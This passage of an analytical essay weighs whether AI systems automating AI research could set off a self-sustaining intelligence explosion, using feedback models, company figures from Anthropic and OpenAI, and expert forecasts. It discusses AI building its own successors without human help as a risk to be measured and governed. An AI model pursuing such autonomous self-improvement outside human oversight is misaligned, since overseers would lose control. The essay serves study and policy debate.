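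Mikhail Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* combines this delay with a measure of feedback, a reproduction number similar to the one for a disease. This number is the gain in research productivity that a small improvement could bring, multiplied by the fraction that survives testing, training and release, and divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. As with Yudkowsky's k, small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next only if the number is above 1. If it is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can't double faster than about every 1.9 years, however much money the developer spends. Cutting the cycle to three months would halve that time.

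The reproduction number can fall as a research approach matures. In Burtsev's main example, further progress is twice as hard once AI is halfway to the approach's limit. If the number started at 2 and the feedback stayed equally strong, it would fall to 1 at the halfway point, and self-amplification would end unless someone found a new approach.

Transfer between companies has the opposite effect. Two companies might each have a reproduction number of 0.7, too low to sustain the process alone. If improvements at each company also contribute 0.4 at the other, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs, the number for the pair is 1.1, which is high enough to sustain it. An estimate for one company could therefore leave out a feedback loop that runs through the industry.

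### What AI companies report about their own research

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much research AI does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company rated its research and development work on an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. AI led or collaborated closely on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

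Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls this the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. But the index measures shares of work, and inferring the pace of research from it requires knowing how much faster each kind of work has become. If the percentages are shares of working time, and the 26% that Claude led took no time at all, research would be only 1.35 times as fast as before. The work in which people and Claude collaborate may matter more. If that work, another 64% of the total, also became twice as fast and the remaining 10% didn't change, research would be about 2.4 times as fast as before.

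A productivity gain in programming can look much smaller when the measure covers more of the job. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's engineers estimated their productivity gain at about fourfold, and technical workers in a METR survey put theirs at 1.4 to 2 times. These groups did different work, so the gap has more than one cause, but Amdahl's rule would produce a gap like this. If programming took up half of an engineer's time and became eight times faster, the engineer would get about 1.8 times as much done.

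The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review, one of the slow steps, has already become the constraint inside Anthropic as Claude writes more code. The number of merged lines is also a poor measure of progress, because longer programs are not necessarily better and some of the extra code may be for experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before.

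In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI described how its researchers use AI and announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". This is a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company had set this goal the previous autumn, with a deadline of September 2026. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

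OpenAI also reported 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Suppose a person used to run one experiment a day and now has agents run three more, two of which aren't worth running. The agents would do three days' work, but useful output would only double.

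Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports results on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later. Choosing what to investigate, unlike reproducing a result, has no clear right answer, so Anthropic compared Claude's choices with those of its human researchers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the better research decision 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The lead is modest, but critics expect such decisions to be one of the steps that hold AI back.

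Cunningham and colleagues find similarly mixed results in companies' reports on their models. The models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but they often fail at complex debugging. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that such benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated research in practice. They propose other measures, including capital's share of research spending, which should rise if AI systems and chips are replacing human labour.

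### A low reading of a rising trend

People who expect an intelligence explosion can reply that all these figures come from the beginning of the process. The share of work that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding work had grown 100-fold in half a year. Cunningham and colleagues themselves think the gain in research productivity per index point is probably increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

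Their average of 9% per point could hide such an increase. Suppose the first eight of the 16 points added nothing to productivity and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain. Each of the last eight would then have added 19%, above the threshold of 15%. But if the true gain was only twofold, each would have added 9%. The answer depends on whether engineers at Anthropic overestimated their productivity gain by a factor of two, which is quite possible.

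The rapid growth in AI labour could also be evidence against an explosion, because it may mean that companies' research input is now growing much faster than threefold a year. If input grows sixfold while algorithmic efficiency still only triples, λ/β is about 0.6 instead of 1, and each index point has to add about 25% to research productivity before growth accelerates. The reply would be much stronger if algorithmic efficiency were also rising faster than before, but estimates of training compute for models released since 2024 are too uncertain to show whether it is.

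Forecasts also leave the question open. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster an 8% chance, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast as before by 2029. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI system that could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028 at 60%. These forecasts could all be right, because a system might automate research completely while improvements became harder as fast as the system got better.

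Ord cautions that no measurement over a short period can confirm an explosion or rule one out, because whether growth keeps accelerating depends on the whole future course of the feedback. Feedback measured above the threshold might be part of a growth spurt, and feedback measured below it might soon rise. He recommends also tracking how the feedback changes over time and how far companies can shorten each round, and he suggests that governments require companies to report their generation times.

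Companies may also slow down on purpose, which would make the feedback look weaker than it is. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown when the company described its progress in automating research.

An experiment inside a company would avoid some of these problems. The company could randomly assign research teams either its newest model or one that scores five points lower on the Epoch index, give every team the same computing budget for experiments, and compare how much each team improved training efficiency. If each point raised productivity by 15%, the teams with the newer model would be about twice as productive. A much smaller difference would mean that most of the gain on benchmarks was not making research more productive. Repeating the experiment with each new model would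 show whether the difference was growing.
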